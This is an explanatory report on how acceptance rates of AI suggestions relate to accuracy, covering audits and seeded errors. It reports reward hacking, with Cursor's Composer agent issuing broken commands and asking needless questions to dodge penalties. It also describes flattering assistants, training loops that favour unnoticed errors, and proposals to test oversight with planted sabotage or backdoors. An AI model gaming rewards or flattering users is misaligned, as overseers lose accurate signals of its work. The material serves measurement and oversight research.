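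It is hard to show that alert volume itself lowers acceptance. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* summarises a UK study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more and felt less vigilant than those who received fewer than 10. But nurses with more alerts may also have had sicker patients or less relevant alerts. At one large hospital, acceptance improved after alerts were cut by 75%, but 92% of the old alerts had been clinically insignificant. The redesign aimed to keep the more useful alerts, and doing so would raise acceptance even if nobody had been fatigued.

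Reviewers can also have good reasons to override alerts repeatedly. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied alerts warning that a patient's genes made certain painkillers a poor choice. Doctors were more likely to override each additional alert. Habituation could explain this, but many alerts concerned refills, and doctors had a reason to ignore those if the patient had already tolerated the drug. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* rightly warns against treating an override as equivalent to fatigue.

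### The least costly action

Fatigue could still explain both why programmers approve 97% of prompts and why doctors override 87% of warnings, if overloaded reviewers choose whichever action takes the least effort. Approving a command lets the work continue, and so does dismissing a drug alert. If this is right, making dismissal harder should raise acceptance.

Data from a Shanghai hospital provide a rough test. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 123,914 prescriptions that a rule-based system had flagged there in 2024. Doctors could ignore some alerts, had to give a written reason to override others, and could not override the rest.

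| Type of alert | To issue the prescription unchanged, the doctor had to | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Do nothing | 1% |
| Warning | Write down a reason | 54% |
| Mandatory | Not possible | 97% |

The pattern fits the explanation, but the hospital did not assign alert types at random. It may have reserved the stricter types for more serious or more certain mistakes, which doctors would have corrected more often anyway. Doctors' responses to the mandatory alerts are weak evidence about their judgment, because they had no choice. The greenhouse gas experiment by Beck and colleagues provides better evidence. Workers who had to type a correction before rejecting a figure rejected fewer figures.

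More alerts don't have to mean less acceptance if doctors find the new ones worth acting on or can't easily dismiss them, so effort is not the whole explanation. In April 2024, pharmacists at the Shanghai hospital rewrote the dosage rules for a children's nasal spray, and the system began flagging thousands of prescriptions that it had previously let through. Between March and May, the monthly number of flagged prescriptions rose from 8,934 to 11,150, while the share that doctors stopped rose from 22% to 40%. Over the year, doctors stopped 85% of the prescriptions flagged for the spray's dosage.

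Plans also don't fit the simple version well. Approving a plan in Claude Code is about as easy as approving a command, yet users reject plans much more often. They probably consider the problems a bad plan would cause later as well as the effort of answering.

### When checking pays

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, includes both costs in an economic model of checking. In its simplest form, a full check finds every error, and the reviewer either makes one or doesn't look at all. Let q be the share of suggestions that are wrong (1 − p), C the cost of checking one suggestion, and L the loss from an error that gets through. Checking pays if

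q × L > C

The break-even error rate is therefore C/L. In Lijo's example, a full check takes nine lookups of 3 minutes each, or 27 minutes, and an error that gets through wastes 10 hours, or 600 minutes. The break-even rate is 27/600 = 4.5%. If 2% of suggestions are wrong, skipping the check wastes 12 minutes on average, so the 27-minute check isn't worthwhile. At 10%, skipping it wastes 60 minutes on average, so the check is worthwhile.

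A reviewer who accepts everything may therefore be making a sensible choice, but the loss often falls on someone else. If the reviewer in this example bears a tenth of it, their own threshold is 27/60, or 45%, and they will skip many checks that their organisation would want.

The threshold also depends heavily on the stakes. Suppose reading a command takes half a minute and a destructive one takes five hours to repair. Reading then saves time on average if more than one command in 600 is destructive. For commands whose worst result is a minute's delay, reading saves time only if more than half go wrong. But reviewers often have to read a command to learn which kind it is.

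In Lijo's fuller model, the reviewer chooses how long to check, not just whether to check. The chance of finding an error rises with time, but each extra minute adds less than the last. If an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with if missed, the first moment of checking saves time overall when the error rate, q, exceeds 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%. The table shows what a reviewer who minimises total time would do at different error rates.

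| Wrong suggestions (q) | Best checking time | Wrong-acceptance rate (f) | Accepted errors per 1,000 suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 17% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 100% | 5 |

As the model improves from 90% to 99% accuracy, the reviewer saves more than 11 minutes per suggestion, but the same number of errors gets through. This means f rises tenfold without any lapse of attention. The rise in f in the rarity experiments could therefore be partly a reasonable response to rare targets, and Evans and colleagues likewise think that caution about reporting rare events is usually adaptive. Whether the figure stays at exactly 8.5 depends on Lijo's assumptions about how quickly people find errors, and on the reviewer knowing q, which few reviewers do.

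Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The reviewer checked short financial briefs, some containing a planted error, and could look up each brief's nine figures in the companies' filings. Its instructions stated the 27-minute and 600-minute times. When Lijo gave it the true error rate, it checked more as that rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either none of the figures or all nine. At 2%, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, just above the threshold, it checked everything in 54% of reviews, and from 10% upwards it did so in all of them. The reviewer was following the arithmetic in its instructions, which is weaker evidence than if it had worked out the times itself.

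A false belief about accuracy did much more damage. Lijo gave an AI reviewer 40 drafts, 30% of which contained an error, and told it that the error rate was 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of them, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer knew the true rate, no final brief contained one. The false belief saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes in expected losses. Lijo then ran another 40 reviews with an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

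## What moves the rate besides accuracy?

The acceptance rate can move by several points without the model getting better or worse. The work, the people doing it, or the way the tool displays suggestions may have changed. Most of these changes are also visible elsewhere in the log, so a team can often identify them without judging any suggestions.

### The mix of tasks

Suppose that programmers accept 60% of suggestions for boilerplate, the repetitive code that every project needs, and 20% of suggestions for hard code. If half of the suggestions are for each, the overall rate is 40%. If boilerplate grows to 70% of suggestions, perhaps because the team has started a new project, the rate becomes

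0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

The model hasn't improved at either kind of code. Its average accuracy may have gone up, but only because more of the work is now boilerplate, which is easier to get right.

A change in the mix can also hide a decline. If both rates had fallen by 3 points over the same period, to 57% and 17%, the overall rate would still have risen from 40% to 45%. A team can detect a mix effect by checking whether the overall rate moves differently from the rates within each category, and can remove it by applying the old mix to the new rates. Here that gives 0.5 × 57% + 0.5 × 17% = 37%, which is 3 points below the original 40%.

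This only works for categories that appear in the log. Programming language is the easiest to record. In the 2022 Copilot data, Ziegler and colleagues found higher acceptance for JavaScript and Python than for TypeScript, so a company that moved work from TypeScript to Python could expect its rate to rise. But the differences can be small. In the JetBrains data that de Moor and colleagues used, each of four languages had 2.2 to 2.5 unaccepted suggestions for every accepted one, which implies acceptance rates between 29% and 31%. Difficulty probably matters more, but few logs record it.

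### Who is working, and when

American Copilot users accepted 21.2% of suggestions during typical working hours, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 23.5% on weekends. For the hypothetical completion tool whose users accept 36% of correct suggestions and 6% of wrong ones, accuracy would have to rise by about 8 points to produce the 2.3-point difference between working hours and weekends.

Acceptance might be higher at weekends because people are more relaxed, or because those who code then are different or have easier projects. Ziegler and colleagues tested this by predicting acceptance from both each user's usual working hours and the time a suggestion appeared. Predicted acceptance was 3.6 points lower for the users who worked most in office hours than for those who worked least in them. Whether the suggestion itself appeared in office hours made a difference of only 0.1 points, which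 could easily be chance. Users also accepted up to 1.9 points more at the times when they usually worked, so an office-hours worker tended to accept less on a rare weekend of coding.

The weekend rise therefore seems to come mainly from a change in who is coding. A public holiday could raise the rate in the same way, because office workers are away. The sign of this effect is a weekly cycle in the overall rate that is much weaker in each person's own rate. Comparing a Monday with earlier Mondays avoids most of the problem, and following a fixed group of users shows whether a rise came from newcomers.

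Individual habits also strongly predict acceptance. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company. Accepted suggestions tended to go to developers and projects that had accepted more in the past, and to follow longer gaps since the previous suggestion. A model built from such features predicted 92% of decisions correctly on data with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections. Past acceptance partly reflects how good the suggestions were for that person, because someone whose work suits the tool will have a high rate both last month and this month. The finding therefore doesn't mean that developers ignored the code.

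The finding that accepted suggestions tended to come from older versions of the editor is harder to explain, because newer versions generally came with newer models. The newer models may have been worse, or people who put off updates may accept suggestions more readily. A team that compares versions without assigning them at random can't distinguish between these explanations.

The acceptance rate also depends on what the programmer is doing when a suggestion appears. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes 21 programmers who reviewed 1,096 suggestions and labelled what they had been doing when each appeared. A model correctly predicted 62% of their decisions without these labels and 84% with them. The programmers already knew which suggestions they had accepted, which may have influenced the labels. Even so, the gap is large, and an ordinary log doesn't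 record whether someone was checking a suggestion or thinking about something else.

### How a suggestion looks

*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) reports that a framework based on confidence and transparency cut overrides of AI diagnoses from 87.6% to 33.3%. No doctor accepted or rejected anything in the study, so the drop is not strong evidence that presentation changes what doctors accept.

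The researchers used 6,689 old records of patients with heart and circulatory disease at a Boston hospital. A language model produced a diagnosis for each, along with ratings of its own confidence and of how clearly it had explained itself. A formula then turned these into a score, and the study counted a diagnosis as overridden if the score fell below a threshold. For diagnoses with the clearest explanations, the formula was

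score = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × similarity + 0.2 × length

with a threshold of 0.55. Similarity measures how closely the diagnosis matches the one in the patient's record, and diagnoses of 30 to 100 characters get the full length score of 1. The override rate fell because the researchers adjusted the weights and thresholds, much as an examiner can raise the pass rate by lowering the pass mark.

The formula can accept a diagnosis that is almost certainly wrong. With a confidence of 0.9, a similarity of only 0.1 and a suitable length, the score is 0.45 + 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.68, well above the threshold. Yu and colleagues don't report how many accepted diagnoses were correct before or after the adjustments, so the lower override rate is not evidence of better decisions. The formula also needs the recorded diagnosis, which a doctor with a new patient wouldn't have. The researchers plan to compare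 the formula's decisions with those of real physicians.

Studies with real users suggest that presentation matters, though its effect isn't always helpful. Yu and colleagues cite research on breast cancer care in which high confidence scores made clinicians trust the AI more but also rely on it too much, which reduced their diagnostic accuracy. A team that added such scores could see acceptance rise even if its suggestions were no more accurate.

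Tone can have a similar effect. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave people one of four versions of the same assistant. One was instructed to put accuracy above agreement, one to be more flattering and one to be less flattering, while the fourth had no special instructions. In a separate test where a simulated user pushed back against the assistant's answers, the accurate version was right 82% of the time, the default version 60% and the most flattering version 9%. Yet users of the accurate version rated it less respectful and less satisfying than users of each other version rated theirs.

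These were ratings of whole conversations about policy questions and emails rather than decisions to accept particular suggestions. The flattering versions also did no better than the default one, so more flattery doesn't always win more approval. But the result makes it plausible that a more accurate model could lose acceptances because it is blunter.

Asking for feedback may affect how people see a system. In experiments reported in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), people who gave feedback on tasks with a correct answer trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether or not the system had improved. A new feedback form could therefore lower acceptance without any change in accuracy, although the experiments measured impressions rather than acceptance.

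When a new interface affects the acceptance rate, the rate changes suddenly on the day of the release, across most users and kinds of task. The team can easily miss this effect if it records only model releases, or if the interface and the model change on the same day. Showing two randomly chosen groups the same suggestions in different designs would separate the effect of the design from that of the model.

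### Which suggestions appear

A display filter is the rule a system uses to choose which suggestions to show. Suppose a tool could show 1,000 suggestions, of which users would accept 300. A filter that hides the weaker half leaves 500 suggestions, of which users accept 250. The acceptance rate rises from 30% to 50%, but users accept 50 fewer suggestions.

The filter may still be worth having, because people also spend time on suggestions they reject. Mozannar and colleagues derive the chance of acceptance above which showing a suggestion saves time:

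break-even chance = (time to read it + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code by hand − time to edit the suggestion)

If reading takes 2 seconds, writing by hand takes 25, editing takes 5 and there is no wait, the break-even chance of acceptance is 2/20, or 10%. Users would have accepted 10% of the hidden half in the example, so the filter neither saves nor wastes time. If reading takes 1 second, the filter adds 500 seconds to users' total time, and if reading takes 4 seconds, it saves them 1,000. The acceptance rate rises from 30% to 50% in all three cases.

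Mozannar and colleagues tested a filter on past data from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who had accepted 22.5% of the suggestions in the test set. The filter would have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those. The researchers estimated that this would raise the acceptance rate to 45.6%, which they called a likely overestimate, but their figures give 38%. Out of every 100 suggestions, the filter would have hidden 52.9, including 4.6 that programmers had accepted, leaving 17.9 acceptances out of 47.1 suggestions. The published calculation subtracts 4.6% of the acceptances instead of 4.6 acceptances per 100 suggestions, so it understates the loss, which is about a fifth of the accepted suggestions.

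A filter also seems to have raised the acceptance rate from 18.4% to 34.2% in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025). It blocked 35% of requests, using signals such as typing speed to predict which suggestions developers would reject.

The filter can't explain the whole rise. Before it was added, developers accepted 427 suggestions from 2,319 requests. If nothing else had changed, the 2,190 later requests would have produced at most about 403 acceptances, even if the filter never blocked a suggestion developers would have accepted. That would be 28.4% of the 1,422 suggestions that got through. Developers accepted 486, so at least 6 of the 16 percentage points came from something else. Most of the nine developers were new to AI tools in their editor and may have been learning to use this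 one. Al Awad and colleagues acknowledge that they compared two periods without random assignment.

Companies have released several models that deliberately show fewer suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes one for Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. GitHub has published similar figures for Copilot's "next edit" feature, which predicts the next change a programmer will make. The last column below multiplies the first two changes together, assuming both are relative to the previous version.

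| Release in 2025 | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot next edit, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edit, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next edit, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The April release had the smallest rise in acceptance rate but by far the largest gain in accepted suggestions. The other three releases gave users far fewer unwanted suggestions and about as many wanted ones as before. Cutting unwanted suggestions was an improvement, especially since developers had complained of too many suggestions. But a rise of over 20% in the acceptance rate doesn't mean the tool became 20% more helpful.

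Filtering can also affect how people use a tool. De Moor and colleagues tested a model that blocked about 20% of requests before JetBrains' tool generated anything, but the number of completions generated fell by only 13.8%. Users had changed how they worked with the tool, which created new opportunities for suggestions.

A filter can raise the rate by changing how much each user's decisions count. Many filters use past behaviour, and recent acceptance was the best predictor in Al Awad and colleagues' model. If one user accepts 40 of 100 suggestions and another accepts 10 of 100, the overall rate is 25%. If the filter then hides half of the second user's suggestions, good and bad alike, that user accepts 5 of 50. Each person still accepts the same share as before, but the overall rate rises to 45 of 150, or 30%, because the more selective user now has less influence on it.

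The clearest sign of a display filter is a drop in the number of suggestions shown. Charting accepted suggestions per hour of work alongside the acceptance rate makes it hard to mistake a stricter filter for a better model.

### Optimising for acceptance

A company that makes the acceptance rate a target can raise it without helping anyone. Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2022 that splitting a suggestion in two would do this, as in the earlier example where the rate rose from 30% to 46% with no extra code. This can also happen unintentionally, because a system optimized for acceptance can end up making shorter suggestions.

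If each line of a suggestion independently has a 90% chance of being what the programmer wants, the chance that all seven lines of a function are right is 0.9⁷, or 48%. A system designed to maximize the chance of acceptance should therefore offer just the first line, even if the programmer would be better off with the whole function.

Mozannar and colleagues tested this idea on 164 short programming problems with known solutions. They trained a model on Copilot logs to predict acceptance, then used it to score every possible cut-off point in each solution, from the first fragment of a word to the complete code. Since all the solutions were correct, the best suggestion would usually have been the complete code. But when the model was given at least one line of the solution, the highest-scoring cut-off was in the first fifth of the remaining text for more than 60 problems, and was the very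 first fragment for at least 40. The logs came from a tool that may already have been biased towards short suggestions, which could partly explain this result.

GitHub built the original Copilot to get the highest acceptance rate possible. Because this risks favouring short, simple suggestions, the company now also optimises for accepted and retained characters. In 2025 it reported that a new completion model had raised the number of these characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

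The two measures can rank tools differently. In this hypothetical comparison, each tool shows 100 suggestions.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions | 40 | 25 |
| Average length | 20 characters | 80 characters |
| Share of accepted text that stays | 90% | 70% |
| Accepted and retained characters | 720 | 1,400 |

Tool A has the higher acceptance rate, but Tool B contributes almost twice as much code. Tool B's users also delete or rewrite more of what they accept, which takes time that neither measure includes.

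Measuring retained characters rewards length. An early version of GitHub's model learned to add too many comments, which are notes that don't affect what the program does, so its developers had to penalise unnecessary ones. The measure also counts wrong code that nobody has noticed yet.

In *The Golden Metrics*, an undated post from the rival vendor Codeium, Nick proposes dividing accepted characters by the number of opportunities to make a suggestion. A company then couldn't improve its figure just by hiding suggestions, because the denominator would still include them. Nick's claim that the measure can't be gamed is too strong, because accepted long comments would also raise it.

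If the acceptance rate rises while accepted suggestions get shorter, the tool may have been optimised for acceptance. If accepted suggestions get longer instead, it makes sense to check how much of the extra text is code that does something.

### Training on reviewers' decisions

Some companies go further and use each decision to train the next model. Jain explains how Cursor does this with reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns it a high reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If a is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

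0.75 × a − 0.25 × (1 − a) = a − 0.25

The model therefore learns to show a suggestion only if the chance that users will accept it is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion. At the time of the report, Cursor could release a new version and collect the data for the next step within two hours.

This formula doesn't depend on whether the suggestion is correct. A wrong suggestion that 86% of users accept scores 0.61 on average, while a correct one that only 20% accept scores -0.05. This makes some sense for completions, because a correct suggestion that nobody wants is a distraction, but it also means the formula rewards errors that users don't notice.

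Logged decisions are imperfect training labels. In the main example at 85% accuracy, 13% of accepted suggestions are wrong and 45% of rejected ones are correct. If the company treats acceptance as a sign of quality, the next model learns from these mistakes. It then produces more of the errors that reviewers tend to miss, and the ones they accept become new training data.

The harm from this loop depends on how often people accept errors compared with correct suggestions. Suppose 80% of a model's suggestions are correct, 10% contain obvious errors and 10% contain plausible errors. Users accept 90% of the correct suggestions, 10% of those with obvious errors and 95% of those with plausible errors, perhaps because code that hides an error message looks tidier than code that deals with it. Each newly trained model then produces each kind of suggestion in proportion to the number users accepted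 in the previous round.

| Rounds of training | Correct | Obvious errors | Plausible errors | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 82.5% |
| 1 | 87.3% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 85.9% | 0.0% | 14.1% | 90.7% |
| 20 | 73.1% | 0.0% | 26.9% | 91.3% |

The first round clearly improves accuracy by removing most of the obvious errors. Accuracy peaks at 87.7% after the second round and then declines, while the acceptance rate keeps rising. If users accepted plausible errors as often as correct suggestions, accuracy would level off at 89%. If they accepted plausible errors less often, those errors would gradually disappear. Real training is far more complicated, but whether it removes or spreads an error still depends on how often users accept that error compared with correct suggestions.

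*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trained its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses, and how the agent exploited flaws in the reward calculation. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid commands, so the agent learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty for failing. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking users clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits was dropping sharply until Cursor caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

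The acceptance rate might well have stayed high throughout, since users reject few edits from an agent that makes only safe ones. Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live use makes such tricks easier to catch, because real users are trying to get work done and won't put up with them. This is convincing for needless questions, which users notice at once, but less so for a subtle bug that surfaces months after the user's acceptance of the edit has gone into the training data.

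Display filters add another problem, because users can't accept or reject suggestions they never see. If a filter wrongly hides a useful kind of suggestion, the log will contain no acceptances that could correct it. De Moor and colleagues therefore had to switch off their existing filters to collect unbiased data for new ones. This made the tool noticeably worse for the affected users, so the researchers had less data to train on.

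GitHub avoids the most direct form of the loop for next edit suggestions by training the model with a separate AI grader, which judges whether an edit is correct and easy to read. Engineers regularly update the grading criteria. But GitHub still uses acceptance, among other measures, to decide which version to release, and it tested nearly thirty candidates in the summer of 2025. Choosing among many candidates this way can also favour errors that users don't notice, though much more weakly than training on every decision.

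### When the line stays flat

A display filter that shows only suggestions users will probably accept can keep the acceptance rate steady while the model gets worse. The filter hides more of the weaker model's suggestions, so users see fewer, but the ones they see may be as acceptable as before.

The acceptance rate can also stay steady while the model becomes less accurate, if reviewers get worse at catching its errors. In the example below, reviewers always accept 98% of correct suggestions but catch fewer and fewer of the wrong ones.

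| | Accuracy (p) | Wrong-acceptance rate (f) | Acceptance rate (A) | Accepted errors per 10,000 suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 95% | 50% | 95.6% | 250 |
| April | 90% | 74% | 95.6% | 740 |
| July | 85% | 82% | 95.6% | 1,230 |

Almost five times as many errors get through in July as in January, but the acceptance rate stays the same.

An exact match like this would be a coincidence, but the two declines can easily happen together. A company might give an agent harder tasks, which causes more mistakes, and also send each reviewer more work. Training on acceptance can have the same result without any change in the reviewers' effort, because the remaining errors are the ones they find hardest to spot.

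The log may still contain hints. If reviewers are checking less, they will probably decide faster, and if more errors are getting through, people may later undo or rewrite more of what they accepted. Neither sign is conclusive, because reviewers also get faster with practice, and programmers also rewrite good code when a project changes direction.

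## How can the accuracy behind the rate be measured?

The most reliable method is an audit sample, in which an independent reviewer rejudges a random selection of accepted and rejected suggestions. Because the acceptance rate is already in the log, a few hundred judgments are enough for useful estimates of accuracy, h, and f.

### Auditing a random sample

Once the team has defined "correct", it draws separate random samples of accepted and rejected suggestions from the log. If reviewers accept 96% of suggestions, a single random sample of 400 would include only about 16 rejections, too few to learn much about them.

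Auditors should see everything the reviewer could see at the time except the reviewer's decision, which might anchor their own. Ideally, they also work out their own answer before they look at the suggestion. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. Its scores differed by an average of 0.85 points from the consensus of twelve experts who hadn't seen the AI's scores, but by only 0.55 points from the final scores of a researcher who had read the AI's comments. The researcher's scores may be the better standard because the researcher had also considered the experts' discussion, but the AI had probably influenced them.

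Suppose reviewers accept 96% of suggestions. Auditors judge 300 of the accepted ones and find 24 wrong. They also judge 100 of the rejected ones and find 60 correct.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all suggestions | 96% | 4% |
| Audited | 300 | 100 |
| Wrong | 24 (8%) | 40 (40%) |
| Correct, per 10,000 suggestions | 8,832 | 240 |
| Wrong, per 10,000 suggestions | 768 | 160 |

The last two rows apply the audit's percentages to 9,600 acceptances and 400 rejections. Accuracy is therefore (8,832 + 240) / 10,000, or about 91%. Reviewers accepted 768 of the 928 wrong suggestions, so f is 83%. They accepted 8,832 of the 9,072 correct ones, so h is 97%, and discrimination is only 0.15.

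This weighting is needed because rejections make up a quarter of the audited suggestions but only 4% of all suggestions. Without it, accuracy would appear to be 336/400, or 84%, and f would appear to be 24/64, or 38%.

With samples of this size, the 95% confidence interval is about 88% to 94% for accuracy and about 75% to 88% for f. Nearly all the uncertainty about accuracy comes from the accepted suggestions, so a team that only wants to know accuracy should spend most of its effort on those. Estimating f also requires a good estimate of how many errors reviewers rejected, and a split of 300 to 100 is close to ideal for estimating f here.

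An audit gives a more precise estimate of accuracy than working backwards from the acceptance rate, and it needs fewer expert judgments. In the earlier example of working backwards, 1,000 judgments left a standard error of 5.3 points. In the audit, 400 judgments give a standard error of 1.5 points, because the calculation doesn't divide by h − f.

Auditors also make mistakes. If they recognise 90% of wrong suggestions but mark 2% of correct ones as wrong, about 6 of the 24 accepted suggestions they marked wrong would be correct. Adjusting for these mistakes changes the results only slightly, to an accuracy of 92% and an f of 79%. But if only 1% of accepted suggestions were wrong, the auditors would mark more correct suggestions as wrong than they would find real errors. A second auditor should therefore check the suggestions that the first marks wrong, along with some that the first marks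 correct.

In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, Luo and Gao (2026) describe a system at Meta for judging conversations between AI agents and customers. They report that even their human reference labels needed revision, and they warn against treating agreement between labellers as accuracy. When errors are rare, two careless auditors who approve everything will agree perfectly, and their agreement may fall once they start finding errors.

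### Why rejections and complaints are not enough

Examining only the suggestions that someone rejected or complained about causes verification bias, the distortion that arises when an earlier decision about a case affects whether anyone checks it. Teams may do this because those cases are already at hand. The German breast-screening study's tally has a gap of this kind for overridden alerts.

In the worked example, a team that audited only rejections would find 160 errors per 10,000 suggestions and miss the 768 that reviewers had accepted. If it assumed that all accepted suggestions were correct, it would estimate accuracy at 98.4% and f at zero. Auditing more rejections would make these estimates more precise but would not reduce their bias.

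Complaints reveal only the accepted errors that somebody noticed and reported. Luo and Gao consider user feedback insufficient as a main source and cite evidence that it can be sparse and come mostly from a small group of users. Complaints may also fall because errors have become harder to notice.

A random audit avoids this bias but is poor at finding rare errors. If auditors find nothing wrong in 300 accepted suggestions, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. For an agent that runs 10,000 commands a week, that would be 100 bad commands each week.

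*To Err Is Human* (2025), which tested an AI tool that looks for mistakes in published papers, shows how a second method can help. The researchers checked the tool's findings in 60 randomly chosen papers where it had flagged something, to see how many of its flags were right. These checks couldn't show how many mistakes the tool had missed, so the researchers also inserted 90 mistakes into 15 papers and counted how many it caught.

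### How to seed errors

A seeded error is a wrong suggestion that the team inserts on purpose. The share of seeded errors that reviewers accept is an estimate of f that the team can get without waiting for natural errors to occur.

Seeded errors work best when they are based on errors the system has actually made. The team takes a correct suggestion and changes only one thing, such as a dose or a file path. Lavinda (2026) proposes this in *Known Good, Known Bad* for testing AI evaluators on chemistry results. If the wording or length also changes, the team can't tell what the evaluator reacted to.

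The seeded errors should vary in type and difficulty. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used four types of error, including wrong numbers and wrong citations, at three levels of severity. It spread the twelve combinations over three copies of each scientific paper, so that no copy contained an unrealistic number of errors, and left a fourth copy clean to count false alarms. With human reviewers, false alarms can be counted on suggestions that auditors have found to be correct.

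Someone then has to test the planted errors, because the first ones are often too easy to catch. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in papers to test AI models, and its first ones were too easy. It made them harder by deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. One deletion removed the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure. Omissions are worth planting in AI drafts too, since two of the four faulty replies that doctors reviewed in the earlier experiment had overlooked signs of serious illness.

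Seeded errors can also be unfair tests. Dong and colleagues altered 34 of the AI's 120 scores by at least two points, but later excluded 8 because the right score was unclear or depended on knowledge from outside the video. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. The experts were fairly good at spotting them. Given one altered score and one sound one, an expert would place more trust in the sound one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. But over a quarter of the scores were altered, and reviewers who rarely see errors would probably do worse.

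The software inserts the seeds at random times and makes them look like any other suggestion. The team should exclude them when it calculates the ordinary acceptance rate. If reviewers accept 150 of 200 seeds, f for errors like these is 75%.

The number of seeds needed depends on the precision the team wants. If the true f is 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points with 50 seeds, 6 points with 200 and 3 points with 800. With 10,000 suggestions a week, seeding 1% of them gives 200 results in two weeks. Ten seeds for one person leave a margin of about 25 points, so individual scores are unreliable until they cover a long period. The margins are also wider when seeds repeat the same trick, because someone who misses it once will probably miss it again.

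The result also depends on the mix of seeds. Suppose half of the seeds are obvious and half are subtle, and reviewers accept 40% of the obvious ones and 90% of the subtle ones. The overall acceptance rate is then 65%. If audits show that 80% of natural errors are subtle, a better estimate of f is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 90% = 80%.

Seeds that are too easy also distort accuracy estimates based on the acceptance rate. In the audit example, where f is really 83%, seeds that gave an f of 60% would raise the accuracy estimate from 91% to 96%.

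### Keeping seeds out of the real world

A seeded error must have no effect even if the reviewer accepts it. The safest design is for the accept button to record the decision and do nothing else when the suggestion is a seed. The software then tells the reviewer that it was a test and shows the real suggestion. At a permission prompt, the reviewer would see a dangerous command that the agent never asked to run, and approving it would run nothing.

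Seeded errors in drafts and code need additional safeguards. If a draft reply to a patient contains a seeded error, the software should block the send button until it has restored the real draft. Programmers may build on an accepted line within seconds, so the editor should remove a seeded line as soon as they accept it, and a separate check should reject any file that still contains one. If that check stops working, seeding should stop too. Reviewers' decisions about seeds must also stay out of the training data, or the next model might learn to produce the errors they accepted.

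Some tests are too dangerous for live work even with these precautions. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose instructing an AI system to sabotage research in a sandbox and measuring how often the company's oversight catches the sabotage. The sandbox is a copy of the working environment where the system can't do real harm. They acknowledge that it is less realistic than live work.

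### The airport precedent

Airports have seeded errors for many years. Threat Image Projection adds pictures of guns or explosives to the X-ray images of real passengers' bags for screeners to spot. The weapon exists only on the screen, so missing it endangers nobody.

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses the results to monitor screeners and hopes the fictional threats also keep them attentive. According to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US government's audit office (GAO), managers must check the scores monthly and send anyone below a target for retraining. The TSA may replace an image that nearly everyone spots with a harder one, and it reviews often-missed images in case they are unrealistically hard. Changing the images keeps the test useful but makes scores from different years hard to compare, so a team that wants to track f over time should leave some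 of its seeds unchanged.

In the 2013 fiscal year, nearly 14% of airports reported no results from the programme, partly because the software was incompatible with new X-ray machines and had been off for long periods. GAO did not discuss the scores because it found the data too unreliable.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose a similar test for AI companies whose agents do research. The companies would plant flaws, such as a code change that adds a backdoor, and measure the share that both AI monitors and human reviewers miss. Besides airports, they cite American clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. They found no published test of this kind for the human reviewers.

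Pistillo and colleagues would plant the flaws across all of the agents' activity, because people review less than 0.01% of it. Planting them only in the reviewed part would measure how well people review, but not how many errors never reach a reviewer.

### Realism, deception and vigilance

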